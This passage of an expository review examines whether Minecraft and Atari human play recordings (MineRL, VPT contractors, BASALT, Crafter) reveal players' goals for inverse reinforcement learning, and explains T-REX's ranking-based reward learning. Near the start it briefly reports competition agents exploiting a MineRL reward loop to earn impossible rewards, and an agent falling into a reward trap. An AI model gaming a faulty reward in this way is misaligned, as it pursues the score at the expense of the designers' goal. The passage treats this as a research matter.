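A reward that researchers write themselves can also contain mistakes. A user of an early version of the MineRL software reported one in a forum post, *Repeated reward for logs and furnace*. Each item was meant to earn its reward once, but the software gave the reward again whenever the number of logs or furnaces a player carried went from zero to one. A player could put down her furnace, break it and pick it up for another 32 points, and doing this 32 times would earn as much as a diamond.

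AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, reported a fault of this kind in its *Announcement*. It said that several entries had earned rewards that should have been impossible, because of a loop in outdated versions of the software. The organisers re-ran top entries and told participants to retrain their agents. The human recordings are less exposed to the problem, since the loop only matters to someone who knows about it, but the episode shows that a "known" reward can be wrong if the code that computes it is faulty.

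MineRL also offers a Dense variant of ObtainDiamond that deliberately rewards the player every time they obtain an item. In that variant, 1,024 logs earn as much reward as one diamond. A player who gathers enough wood could therefore outscore one who mines a diamond, though both may have played sensibly toward their own goals.

### Paid contractors

The other large collection comes from OpenAI. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an agent on Minecraft videos from the internet, but those videos don't show which keys the player pressed. The team paid people to let it record their play, and used the recordings to train a network that predicts the key presses in other videos. The team then used those predictions to train a policy to copy about 70,000 hours of online play.

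The contractors came from Upwork, a website for freelance work, and earned $20 an hour. They did not need previous experience. OpenAI took applications for a day and picked the first ten people at random, adding others later. The results in the paper draw on about 4,500 hours of their play, which cost around $90,000. The recorder saved video at 20 frames a second, along with the player's actions and the state of the game.

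At first the only instruction was to play survival mode as they normally would. Later the team asked for particular tasks:

- collecting as much wood as possible with only wooden or stone tools
- starting a new world every 30 minutes
- building a basic house in 10 minutes from simple materials
- making a diamond pickaxe within 20 minutes, from a new world and an empty inventory

The pay was not salient in Smith's sense because it was hourly, and a contractor who found no diamonds earned as much as one who found ten. The link between reward and goal depends on the instruction and on the contractor's willingness to follow it. MineRL's players received play money based on their performance, whereas these contractors received real money for their time alone.

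Some evidence suggests that contractors followed the instructions. Players who had to make a diamond pickaxe made an iron one in 57% of attempts, found a diamond in 15% and finished the diamond pickaxe in 12%, so most of those who found diamonds went on to make the tool. If a researcher scored a hundred such attempts by MineRL's milestones, about 15 would tie at 1,571 points and another 42 at 547, so more than half would have one of only two scores.

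The roughly 420 hours of house-building recordings are harder to score. Contractors commonly spent their first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools, before gathering materials and starting to build. An item reward would reward the tools but miss most of what followed, because no single event marks a good house. The designers of BASALT, a Minecraft competition with human judges, chose tasks of this sort because they are hard to score by rule.

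Researchers can count diamonds just as easily in the free-play recordings, but the contractors had no reason to look for them. Researchers therefore need to know which instruction the contractors were given for each recording. According to OpenAI's notes on the release, copied in *Contractor Demonstrations*, a change in the recorder's main version number generally means a new instruction or a new recording feature. Sometimes the team kept the same version and had contractors change their usernames instead. According to the notes, answering one contractor's question could also change how people behaved, so even recordings from a single version may mix slightly different tasks.

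The screen can also reveal part of the reward, because a row of icons along the bottom shows some of what the player is carrying. Baker and colleagues kept this row in the images their agents see, while the MineRL simulator removes it. A method trained on images with the icons could learn to recognize the logs and pickaxes there, much as an Atari method could learn to read the digits of the score.

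The team used item rewards to train the agent, not to study what contractors wanted. After learning to copy online play, the agent practised in the game for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, earning a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. It matched or beat people on every item except the diamond pickaxe. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a subtle trap in the reward that the agent fell into even though it had started from human strategies.

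### Learning from recordings alone

An agent that practises in the real game can discover things that no player did. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented Dreamer 3, an agent that found diamonds by practice, without any human data. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 3's successor, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of contractor recordings and did not let it play the game until they tested it.

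The training has three stages. The agent first learns a world model, a network that predicts the next frames of the video from the previous ones and the player's actions. It then learns to predict, for a given task, what a contractor would do next and when the reward will arrive. Finally, it practises inside the world model and adjusts its play to earn more of the predicted reward. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from the way people play.

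The rewards come from events that OpenAI's software had logged. Hafner and colleagues defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log, crafting a furnace and using an iron pickaxe. For each task $q$ the label is

$$r_t^{(q)}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if event } q \text{ occurs at step } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The same recording can be labeled with rewards for many tasks, whatever the player was trying to do. A contractor who cut down a tree to improve the view from her house supplies a successful example of mining a log. Her key presses are still useful for training a capable agent, because they show how to cut wood regardless of why she did it. But the team pooled recordings made under several instructions, including long stretches of free play, so the labels record what happened in the game but not what the players intended.

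The test consisted of 1,000 one-hour games, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. Dreamer 4 found a diamond in seven of them (0.7%). None of the agents that only imitated the contractors or the online players found any. The last column of the table applies MineRL's milestone values to the success rates that Hafner and colleagues report for all twelve items.

| Agent | Iron pickaxe | Diamond | Average return |
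|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | 29.0% | 0.7% | 256 |
| Dreamer 4's world model, imitation only | 16.9% | 0% | 198 |
| Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, imitation only | 11.2% | 0% | 158 |
| Imitation from scratch, with tasks | 0.6% | 0% | 77 |
| Baker and colleagues' imitation policy, fine-tuned on early-game videos | 0% | 0% | 6 |

The fairest comparison is between the top two rows, where the agents share a world model and differ only in whether they practised inside it. Dreamer 4 got seven diamonds and the imitator got none, but this is a small sample. If the two agents were equally good, all seven would still go to the same one about 1 time in 64. The iron pickaxes are firmer evidence, since Dreamer 4 succeeded in 290 games and the imitator in 169. Dreamer 4's average return is 29% higher than the imitator's by MineRL's values, but only 4% higher (8.7 against 8.4) with one point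 per milestone, because the agents do about equally well on the early items.

Dreamer 4 outperformed imitation but did not outperform the contractors. Contractors asked to make a diamond pickaxe found diamonds in 15% of attempts and made iron pickaxes in 57%, with at most 20 minutes per attempt, while the agent had an hour.

Hafner and colleagues also say that Dreamer 4 beat OpenAI's imitation policy with 100 times less data. They count all 270,000 hours of online video that Baker and colleagues collected, but the policy learned from only the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so a ratio of about 28 is more accurate.

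Much of the agent's success depended on being told what to do next. During the test, the team gave it a fixed list of tasks, which started with collecting ten logs, making planks, and making and placing a crafting table, and ended with diamonds. The imitation agent built on the same world model made iron pickaxes in 16.9% of games with this list but in only 0.1% without any task input, a bigger difference than practice made. Dreamer 4 is therefore not an example of IRL. It learned to recognise rewards that the researchers had labelled and followed a task order that they had written, so it did not have to infer that diamonds were the goal.

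### Recent uses of the recordings

Researchers were still training agents on the contractor recordings in 2026. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) used a mix of free play, early-game play, house building and diamond hunting. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) trained a network on about 3,000 hours of recorded play to plan by generating video. A second network, which learned from 140 hours of practice in the game, turns the video into actions. By that paper's count, the OpenAI agent had practised for 230,000 hours.

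*GameWAM* (2026) makes the most extensive reuse of logged events. It searched the contractor recordings for identifiable events and used clips of the play around each one to teach a model to follow instructions. A clip around the moment a log block breaks can become an example of following the instruction to chop wood, though the contractor may have received no such instruction and may only have been clearing a path. This mistake is harmless for a model that has to learn what chopping looks like. But an IRL researcher who treated the label as the contractor's goal would mark a method wrong for correctly inferring that the contractor was trying to get somewhere else.

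## Whether players actually pursue the score

A player may finish with a low score because she could not do better, wanted something else, or stopped playing early. Researchers who use the score as a known reward assume the first explanation. If either of the others is true, the score is the wrong standard for judging what a method has inferred from her play.

### One key, three players

Consider an invented example from Montezuma's Revenge. Three people play a hundred games each, and each of them takes the first key in 30.

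The first player is a novice who tries for the key in every game but usually fails. The second is skilled but doesn't care about the key. She likes to explore the maze, and in 30 games she happens to walk over the key. The third wants the key and can reach it easily, but she only plays while waiting for a bus and abandons most games in the first minute.

The chance that a player takes the key is

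$$P(\text{key})=\ell\,q\,k$$

where $\ell$ is the chance that she plays for long enough, $q$ is the chance that she then goes to the key, and $k$ is the chance that she gets there alive. For the novice this is $1\times1\times0.3$, for the explorer $1\times0.3\times1$, and for the bus passenger $0.3\times1\times1$. All three come to 0.3, so counting keys will never separate these players, however many games they record.

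The bus passenger is the easiest to identify, because her recordings end while her character is still alive. The novice and the explorer are harder to identify. Their failed games could differ if the novice dies on her way to the key and the explorer goes elsewhere. But a novice who doesn't know where the key is will also wander, and then the recordings may look the same.

A researcher could distinguish the explorer from the novice by offering five dollars for each key. The explorer would then have a reason to fetch it, so her $q$ would rise towards 1 and she would take the key in nearly every game. The novice was already trying, so she would stay near 30% until she improved. Over twenty games, the novice would collect about six keys and the explorer close to twenty. Smith ran a similar test in his laboratory markets when he raised buyers' values and observed how prices responded.

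Without the bonus, a method can underestimate or overestimate how much a player wants the key. One that treats play as near-optimal would infer from the 70 missed keys that neither woman much wants the key, which is wrong about the novice. One that learns from games ranked by score would infer from both sets of recordings that the key is valuable, because games with the key rank above games without it. That is wrong about the explorer, but the benchmark would still count it as a success because the final test is the game score.

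### Signs of skill and signs of stopping

In some datasets, researchers can identify players who stopped early. Kurin and colleagues recorded at each time step whether the game had ended, so abandoned games can be separated from those in which the player lost her last life.

The team also divided the recordings into four groups by final score and plotted when players received each reward. All the groups had access to the same rewards, but the top 5% reached them sooner than the group below. The weaker players could have wanted points and been slower at getting them, or they could have been only wandering. And since the team formed the groups by score, the top group had to collect points faster or for longer, whatever its members wanted.

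People also stop playing without leaving the game. Baker and colleagues found that the most common action in human Minecraft play, at 35% of the total, was to press no key and not move the mouse. They suggest that players may be waiting for something in the game, pausing between actions or fetching a glass of water. A method that treats every time step as a choice would mistake these breaks for a preference for standing still. Pauses also affect policies trained to copy human play. Early versions were often idle more than 95% of the time, and the team improved them by removing pauses from the training data.

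The recordings for BASALT, the Minecraft competition with human judges, include a deliberate signal that the player has finished. In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) released over 13,000 attempts at four tasks, such as finding a cave or building a house to match a village. Each task has a written description and no reward function, and the player decides when to end the attempt. Players ended 95% of attempts themselves, and in the rest they died or ran out of time. The team counts every attempt that the player ended as a success, which is a little generous because a bored player can end an attempt without completing the task.

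### Which goals go with human-looking play?

Another approach is to record agents that play in different ways, measure how well each one meets various goals, and see which measure correlates best with similarity to human play. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) did this for the score and for three intrinsic objectives, which are goals defined without the game's reward. It covered Breakout, Seaquest, Montezuma's Revenge and Minecraft's Treechop task. The human play consisted of about 250,000 frames per Atari game from Atari-HEAD and about 460,000 Minecraft frames from MineRL.

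They compared seven agents. One pressed buttons at random and one did nothing. A third, PPO, learned from points alone. The other four each used one of two curiosity methods, ICM or RND, which reward an agent for reaching screens it predicts badly. The team trained each method once on curiosity alone and once on curiosity plus points. They did not use ICM in Minecraft, so there were 26 pairs of an agent and a game. Each agent played 100 million frames of each Atari game and 12 million of Minecraft, and the analysis covers all of it, including the clumsy early play.

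To compare what agents and people saw, the team shrank every screen to a grey grid of 8×8 cells with four levels of brightness. If $A$ is the set of different coarse screens an agent reached and $H$ is the set that people reached, human similarity is the overlap

$$S=\frac{|A\cap H|}{|A\cup H|}$$

or the number of screens in both sets divided by the number in either.

The team then calculated four other quantities for each agent:

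- **Task reward** is the average number of points per time step.
- **Input entropy** measures how widely and evenly the agent spreads its time over different screens. If $p_i$ is the share of time on coarse screen $i$, it is $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$. An agent that always sees the same screen has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its time equally among four screens has $\ln 4\approx1.39$.
- **Information gain** measures how much the agent's experience would teach an observer about the game's rules. For every screen and action, the observer starts with no idea which screen comes next. The gain is the total drop in that uncertainty, $\sum_{x,a}(H_{\text{before}}-H_{\text{after}})$, where $H$ with a subscript stands for uncertainty and no longer for the human screens.
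- **Empowerment** measures the agent's influence over what it sees. It is $H[a\mid x]-H[a\mid x,x']$, or how much the next screen $x'$ reveals about the action $a$ that the agent took at screen $x$. It is high when an agent uses many different actions and each has a visibly different result.

The correlations across all 26 pairs were as follows.

| | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
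|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic objectives over task rewards for building agents that behave like human players. They say that all three objectives are more closely related to human similarity than reward is. This is true of entropy and information gain, but empowerment's 0.66 is no better than reward's 0.67.

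### The results game by game

The pooled figures hide large differences between games. The first two columns of numbers in the next table are the published correlations with human similarity. The last two are the same correlations recalculated without the agent that did nothing, from the team's published values for each agent.

| Game | Reward | Entropy | Reward, without the idle agent | Entropy, without the idle agent |
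|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Seaquest | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Treechop | 0.96 | 0.89 | – | – |

The idle agent comes last on nearly every measure, and one such outlier can produce a high correlation by itself. When it is excluded from the Montezuma's Revenge results, human similarity no longer correlates with entropy but correlates almost perfectly with reward. That correlation with reward also depends heavily on one agent, RND with points, which earned four times as much as the next best agent and had by far the highest overlap with people. Because there are only seven agents per Atari game and five in Treechop, the team presents the separate correlations as exploratory and not statistically significant.

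The published values for Treechop have too few digits for the same calculation. None of the agents learned to collect much wood. The four active agents, including the random one, all earned between 0.0011 and 0.0013 logs per time step, so the correlation of 0.96 mostly reflects the gap between these four and the agent that stood still.

The Seaquest results best support the team's conclusion. PPO, which was rewarded only for points, scored five times as much as the random agent but had half as much overlap with human players. Its input entropy was barely higher than the random agent's, so it had probably settled into a narrow way of scoring that people don't use.

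However, the highest-scoring agent in every game also had the highest overlap with people, although in Breakout it tied with two others. The agent with the highest entropy had the highest overlap only in Breakout. The top scorers in the three Atari games had all trained on curiosity plus points, so these results fit a mixture of the two goals at least as well as curiosity alone.

### From similar screens to similar motives

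The study compares agents with people and does not measure what the people wanted. Someone who cares only about points in Breakout will still see many different screens, because every brick she hits earns points and changes the picture. A curious agent that breaks bricks to see something new will reach many of the same screens. Reward and entropy correlate at 0.85 across the Breakout agents, so human-like play in that game is weak evidence of which one a person was pursuing.

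The overlap measure can also favour agents that visit many screens. Suppose people saw 100 coarse screens. An agent that saw 10 of these and nothing else has an overlap of 10/100, or 0.10. An agent that saw 50 of them and 150 that no person saw has an overlap of 50/250, or 0.20. The second agent is rated twice as similar to people, though people never saw three quarters of its screens. Since input entropy rises with the number of screens an agent visits, some of the correlation of 0.89 may come from how overlap is calculated.

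The overlap also ignores how often a screen appeared. When Matusch and colleagues used a measure that accounts for frequency (Jensen–Shannon divergence), reward's correlation with human similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.26 and entropy's from 0.89 to 0.77. The order stayed the same, which supports the team's ranking, but reward's correlation depends on the definition of similarity.

In absolute terms, none of the agents was much like a person. The highest overlap was 3.5% in Breakout, 1.2% in Montezuma's Revenge, 0.4% in Seaquest and 0.004% in Treechop. The overlap was low partly because the team had 400 times as many frames from each Atari agent as from people.

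The correlation between information gain and human similarity depended on the formula. The standard version, which counts repeated observations, gave −0.36. The team instead counted each distinct transition once, which gave 0.79. They argue that in games this predictable, seeing a transition again teaches an observer nothing new. That is reasonable, and two other formulas gave 0.84, but the team also says it chose this version because it worked better in practice.

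Twenty-six pairs are few, and they are not independent, since the same seven agents recur across the games. The gap between 0.89 and 0.67 would be unlikely to arise by chance if the pairs were independent, but because they are not, the evidence is weaker than the count suggests. Matusch and colleagues, who presented the work at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, acknowledge that the human datasets are small. They also say it is unclear what instructions the players received, which could affect whether the players focused on the apparent task or played more freely. This uncertainty about instructions is the most serious limitation for judging whether people pursue the score.

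### Play with no score at all

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) removed the score in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, a study of 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 playing Crafter. Crafter is a simple Minecraft-like game in which players gather materials, build tools, eat, drink and fight. A short video explained the buttons without mentioning any aim. Participants could play for up to 20 minutes and stop whenever they liked. A player whose health ran out started again in a new world.

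The researchers had a list of achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, that the players did not know about. The main measure was the average share of these achievements that a player unlocked per life. The researchers also measured how much of the map each player visited and how far she progressed through achievements that depend on earlier ones.

For comparison, the team trained agents on two intrinsic objectives, one that rewards reaching the edge of familiar territory and one that rewards seeing a variety of states. A third type of agent received an explicit reward of one point for each new achievement in a life, with 0.1 added for gaining health and 0.1 subtracted for losing it. The team trained each type 13 times, for a million time steps each.

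Adults did better on every measure than the agents with intrinsic objectives. The reward-trained agent did about as well as the adults on achievements per life, the measure closest to its own reward. The agents needed over a hundred times as much play to reach human levels.

These adults had no score and no stated goal, yet they collected about as many achievements per life as an agent trained to collect them. Someone who didn't know how the study worked might score their recordings by achievements and conclude that the players were pursuing that score. A high return therefore doesn't prove that the player was trying to earn it.

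This could happen in at least two ways. Crafter's designer attached an achievement to every meaningful change a player can bring about, so a curious person will unlock them just by trying things. Players may also have brought goals from Minecraft, which 54% of the adults and 77% of the children had played. Anyone who knows Minecraft knows to make a pickaxe next.

Lidayan and colleagues also calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment for every player. Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain was not linked to achievements. The team suggests that a player can gain plenty of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. This suggests that looking for new things is most useful early on, and that learning to control them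 matters more later.

The earlier study found the reverse, with information gain doing well and empowerment coming last. But Matusch and colleagues asked which agents saw the same screens as people, while Lidayan and colleagues asked which people made the most progress, and the two teams used different formulas. In the Crafter study, a player's state includes what she is carrying, so making a pickaxe puts her in a new state and tends to raise her entropy. A player who only wanted tools would show the same correlation as one seeking novelty.

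The Crafter data also show that it is risky to treat early stopping as failure. Many more children than adults quit before their time was up, including some who were making very rapid progress.

### Evidence closer to the motive

Players sometimes state their goals aloud. Lidayan and colleagues transcribed what consenting participants said to themselves while playing and used a language model to pick out children's remarks that expressed a goal, such as needing meat or wanting to reach a tree. About 21% of the children's remarks expressed a goal, compared with 10% for adults. Children who stated goals more often also tended to unlock more achievements per life (correlation 0.8), but this comes from only ten children, and the team describes the analysis as preliminary.

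One player said, "um maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die." What followed would look like bad play by any ordinary measure of return, and only the remark shows that it was deliberate. A researcher with such remarks for a whole dataset could check an IRL method against them directly, but many participants said nothing.

Questionnaires can fill some of these gaps if they include the right questions. In the Atari pilot by Jarma Montoya and colleagues, the standard questions after each session covered how players felt and how challenging they found the game. The answers do not show whether a player was trying to score.

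Eye movements are a continuous but less explicit record of what a player is pursuing. Zhang and colleagues predicted with high accuracy where their Atari players would look, which they attribute partly to players looking mostly at things associated with reward. They also noticed that players often held down a key until they reached an intermediate goal, then let go and planned the next move. Both observations suggest that the players were trying to score, but they don't rule out other goals involving the same objects.

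Changing the instructions is a more direct test, and the BASALT recordings come close to doing that. Contractors clicked the right mouse button, which places blocks, about 180 times per attempt when building a house and between 20 and 40 times when making a waterfall or an animal pen. The average attempt lasted one minute for finding a cave and six and a half minutes for building a house. Instructions evidently have a large effect on what people do in Minecraft, even when they aren't paid for results.

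Researchers can use game logs to test which of several possible motives best predicts a player's next choice. Lidayan and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Brändle and colleagues of Little Alchemy, a game in which players combine elements to create new ones. People appeared to favour actions that gave them more possible actions later, which is a form of empowerment. This test works best where the motives would lead to different choices. In Breakout, a player who wants points and one who wants new screens should both hit the ball, so that choice does little to distinguish them.

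Researchers could run the bonus experiment described earlier with CrowdPlay's software, which lets them pay workers for chosen events in a game. They could offer a randomly chosen half of the workers a bonus for taking the key and keep everything else the same. If those workers took the key no more often than the others, and the bonus was large enough for people to care about, that would suggest the others had already been trying for it.

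### How well each dataset induces the goal

The next table applies Smith's three conditions for an induced value (nonsatiation, saliency and dominance, in that order) to the main collections.

| Recordings | Is more always better? | Can players see the link? | Does it outweigh other motives? | Score as a known reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Grand Challenge, Kurin and colleagues | Only if they care about points | Yes, from the score and progress bars | Unknown; unpaid volunteers | Uncertain, especially for low scores |
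| Atari-HEAD, Zhang and colleagues | Probably | Yes; they knew the games | Probably, judging by the results | Good, but inferred from performance |
| CrowdPlay with a bonus per point | Yes | Yes, from a payment display | Depends on the size of the bonus | Potentially the best |
| MineRL set tasks, Guss and colleagues | Yes, until the task ends | Yes | Doubtful; play money | Good for the task the player chose |
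| MineRL Survival | No; pay is for time | No | No | None |
| OpenAI contractors asked for a diamond pickaxe, Baker and colleagues | No; pay is hourly | No, but the instruction is clear | The instruction seems to | Fair |
| OpenAI contractors in free play | No; pay is hourly | No | No | None |
| BASALT, Milani and colleagues | No; pay is hourly | No, but the instruction is clear | The instruction seems to | None, but a goal in words |

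The ratings in the last column are judgements, and individual recordings can differ from them. This is clearest for the volunteers on Kurin and colleagues' website. Someone who finished a game of Ms. Pac-Man with 29,000 points was almost certainly trying to score, because surviving that long is difficult without understanding the game, and the game is mostly about clearing the maze. A finished game with 300 points could have come from a beginner trying to score or from someone who wanted to see what the ghosts do.

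In MineRL, the player's choice of task is better evidence of her goal than the play money. A person who selects the diamond task from a menu has stated her goal before starting, which no Atari volunteer did. She could still change her mind and build a cabin, so the choice is the strongest evidence when her later actions fit it.

A researcher could keep only the recordings in which the player was clearly pursuing the score, but these mostly show skilled play and contain few of the mistakes needed to test whether an IRL method can infer the reward from imperfect play. Paying ordinary players a bonus per point would avoid this tradeoff, because the evidence of their goal would come from the payment rule rather than their skill.

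## How T-REX turns a ranking by score into a reward function

Brown and colleagues designed Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) to learn from the flawed play of ordinary demonstrators. It first fits a reward function to a ranking of the recorded games, then trains an agent on that reward.

### Earlier attempts on Atari

A year before T-REX, IRL had barely worked on Atari. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) tried adversarial IRL, then a leading method for simulated robots. It trains two networks against each other. One plays the game, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish that play from the demonstrations. The discriminator also provides the first network's reward, which rises as the play becomes harder to distinguish from the demonstrations.

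The demonstrations were eight games by a program that had trained on the true score, so neither weak play nor an unclear goal could explain a failure. The basic version still never beat random play on Atari, and it scored zero in the racing game Enduro. The team then gave the discriminator more of the agent's past play to learn from, and the agent learned to accelerate and stay on the road. But it kept hitting other cars and finished far below the demonstrator's 400-odd points. Brown and colleagues describe these attempts as unsuccessful, which is fair to the scores but leaves out the progress in Enduro.

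Tucker and colleagues blame the size of the input, among other things. An Atari agent sees four small screens at a time, or 28,224 numbers, while one of the hardest simulated robots supplies only 376. Rewards in games also change abruptly, since a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. The reward function also keeps changing while the agent learns from it. T-REX avoids this by finishing the reward function before the agent starts to play.

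### From a ranking to a reward

T-REX starts with $m$ demonstrations, $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m$, ranked from worst to best. They contain the screens but not the joystick movements or the scores, so the method has no information about how many points separate one game from another. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), which applies T-REX to the recorded work of language-model agents, likewise uses its scores only to decide which record in a pair is better.

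A neural network then assigns a reward to each moment of play. Its input is a stack of four consecutive frames, because a single frame of Breakout doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Its output is one number, $\hat r_\theta(s)$, where $s$ is the stack of frames and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Adding up these numbers gives the learned return of a trajectory:

$$\hat J_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}\hat r_\theta(s)$$

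The weights should make this sum larger for the better of any two games. To measure how far they are from doing so, Brown and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for paired comparisons. It turns two sums into a probability that trajectory $j$ is better than trajectory $i$:

$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}$$

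If $j$ actually ranks higher, the cross-entropy loss for the pair is $-\ln P$. The loss is close to zero when the network assigns the correct ranking a probability near 1, and it grows large as that probability approaches 0.

Suppose the network's predicted rewards sum to 2 for the worse trajectory and 3 for the better one. The predicted probability that the better one ranks higher is $e^3/(e^2+e^3)=20.09/27.48$, or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the sums were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss over many such pairs.

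The size of each adjustment depends on how wrong the network is. As the better sum increases, the loss falls at a rate of $1-P$, which is 0.27 for the pair above. If the sums were 2 and 8, the rate would be only 0.002, so pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no further effect.

The adjustment raises the reward of every moment in the better trajectory, including the blunders, and lowers the reward of every moment in the worse one. If an observation is equally common in both, these changes roughly cancel. Observations that are more common in better play end up with a higher reward. T-REX therefore learns a reward for particular moments from labels for whole games, without anyone marking which moments were good.

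Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 102 and 103 also give 0.73. When the two trajectories are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward of every moment doesn't change the loss. The ranking therefore doesn't determine whether an uneventful second of play should have a positive or a negative reward.

### Twelve games, thousands of clips

Brown and colleagues used only 12 demonstrations per Atari game, which make $12\times11/2=66$ pairs. That is very little data for training a neural network on images, so they cut the games into clips of 50 to 100 observations and trained on 6,000 pairs of clips. A clip lasts about three to seven seconds in the usual Atari set-up, where an agent acts once every four frames. They labelled the clip from the better game as the better clip. *TROFI* (2025), which learns from a fixed set of recordings without further play, uses the same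 loss and also trains on clips.

This assumes that the player with the higher score plays better for most of the game. Some labels will be wrong, because a clip of the stronger player may show her losing a life while a clip of the weaker player shows him shooting a whole row of aliens. These errors tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs if the stronger player usually plays better. But if she scored higher only because her game lasted longer, the errors won't cancel out, because a typical clip of her play looks like a typical clip of anyone else's.

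Brown and colleagues also restricted where the clips could start. They picked a clip from the worse game at random, then one from the better game that started at the same observation number or later. Without this rule, the full wall of bricks at the start of a good Breakout game could count as better than the half-broken wall late in a bad one. They found that the rule improved results, and suggest that it also encourages reward functions that rise as a player makes progress.

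T-REX assumes that progress goes one way. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPLASH!* that this makes the earliest moments of a game a lower limit on the learned reward. The assumption is a poor fit for contests such as capture the flag, where a losing team should get a lower reward than one that has just started.

Because the rule never lets the better clip start earlier than the worse one, a reward function that only rose with elapsed time would order every pair correctly, except pairs that start at the same time. The network isn't given the elapsed time, but the frames contain signs of it, such as missing bricks. A network can therefore fit the training pairs well while using very little of the information the ranking adds. Rewarding these signs can still produce good play, because they usually accompany a higher score.

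In Enduro, an agent trained on short clips scored no points, so the team instead used 2,000 pairs of whole games, keeping one frame in every three to six from each game. A whole game shows the overall result of a race, which a short clip may not.

### Hiding the score and training the agent

Brown and colleagues covered the score and the number of lives in every game to keep the network from reading the score off the screen. They also hid the count of remaining enemies in the space shooter Beam Rider, the car's race position in Enduro, and the divers collected and the oxygen meter in Seaquest. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had already taken similar precautions and blacked out the speedometer in Enduro.

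Masking assumes that the researcher can find every indicator that would reveal the ranking, and that the reward function doesn't need any of them. The second assumption can be a problem in Seaquest, where the player has to surface before her oxygen runs out. If the oxygen meter is masked, the network can't directly reward her for surfacing in time.

The agent then trains on the finished reward function for 50 million frames with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The learned rewards have no natural scale, so T-REX first passes each one through a sigmoid function, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

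The sigmoid keeps individual moments in the same order but can change the order of their sums. Two moments with rewards of 4 and 0 have a higher sum than two with rewards of 1.5 each. After the sigmoid, the first pair comes to $0.98+0.50=1.48$ and the second to $0.82+0.82=1.64$. The agent may therefore prefer steady, fairly good play to a brilliant moment that had a higher total under the original function. The sigmoid also makes every reward positive, so the agent earns something for staying alive even when nothing happens. This helps in most games, but it doesn't follow from the ranking.

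### Why a ranking can point beyond the best game

T-REX can use a ranking of poor games to identify a better one. In an invented example, three people play Space Invaders, and a researcher ranks their games by score.

| Game | Aliens hit | Shots fired |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 5 | 40 |
| Middle | 10 | 30 |
| Best | 20 | 60 |

Let the learned reward be $w$ for each alien and $v$ for each shot. The middle game must have a higher return than the worst, so $5w-10v>0$. The best must have a higher return than the middle, so $10w+30v>0$. Both hold only if $w$ is positive and $v$ lies between $-w/3$ and $w/2$. The ranking therefore determines the sign of the reward for aliens but not for shots.

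A game that nobody played, with 36 aliens hit and 50 shots fired, would have a return higher than the best player's by $16w-10v$, which is more than $11w$ for any permitted $v$. Every reward function of this form that fits the ranking therefore ranks the unseen game first. An agent that maximises such a reward is rewarded for hitting more aliens than any of the three players did.

Standard IRL would instead look for a reward under which the best demonstrated game, with 20 aliens and 60 shots, is close to the best possible result. A reward for aliens alone wouldn't work, because a game with 36 aliens would earn much more. The method would have to choose a reward that makes extra aliens worthless or favours this player's particular habits.

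*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives a more formal account. In one of its examples, an agent chooses among three destinations, one best, one acceptable and one terrible. A demonstrator who always goes to the best destination never shows how the other two compare, so a reward of 1 for the best and 0 for the others explains her behaviour perfectly. If the way to the best destination later closes, an agent with that reward has no reason to avoid the terrible one. A ranking of trips to all three would have shown that the acceptable destination is better.

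They also prove that a complete ranking of all policies leaves no more candidate reward functions than the optimal policy alone does. This result is reassuring, but it doesn't quite cover T-REX, which has a dozen poorly played games and no optimal policy.

Another of their results gives a sense of how quickly comparisons can narrow the choice. A random comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so removing $x$ per cent of them takes

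$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$$

comparisons, or about seven for 99%. Real comparisons are less informative. The 66 pairs from 12 ranked games follow from just 11 comparisons between neighbours, because if the third game beats the second and the second beats the first, the third must beat the first. Brown, Goo and Niekum acknowledge that drawing truly random comparisons is not feasible in practice.

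Their main theorem states a condition that guarantees an agent will outperform the average demonstration:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal D)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

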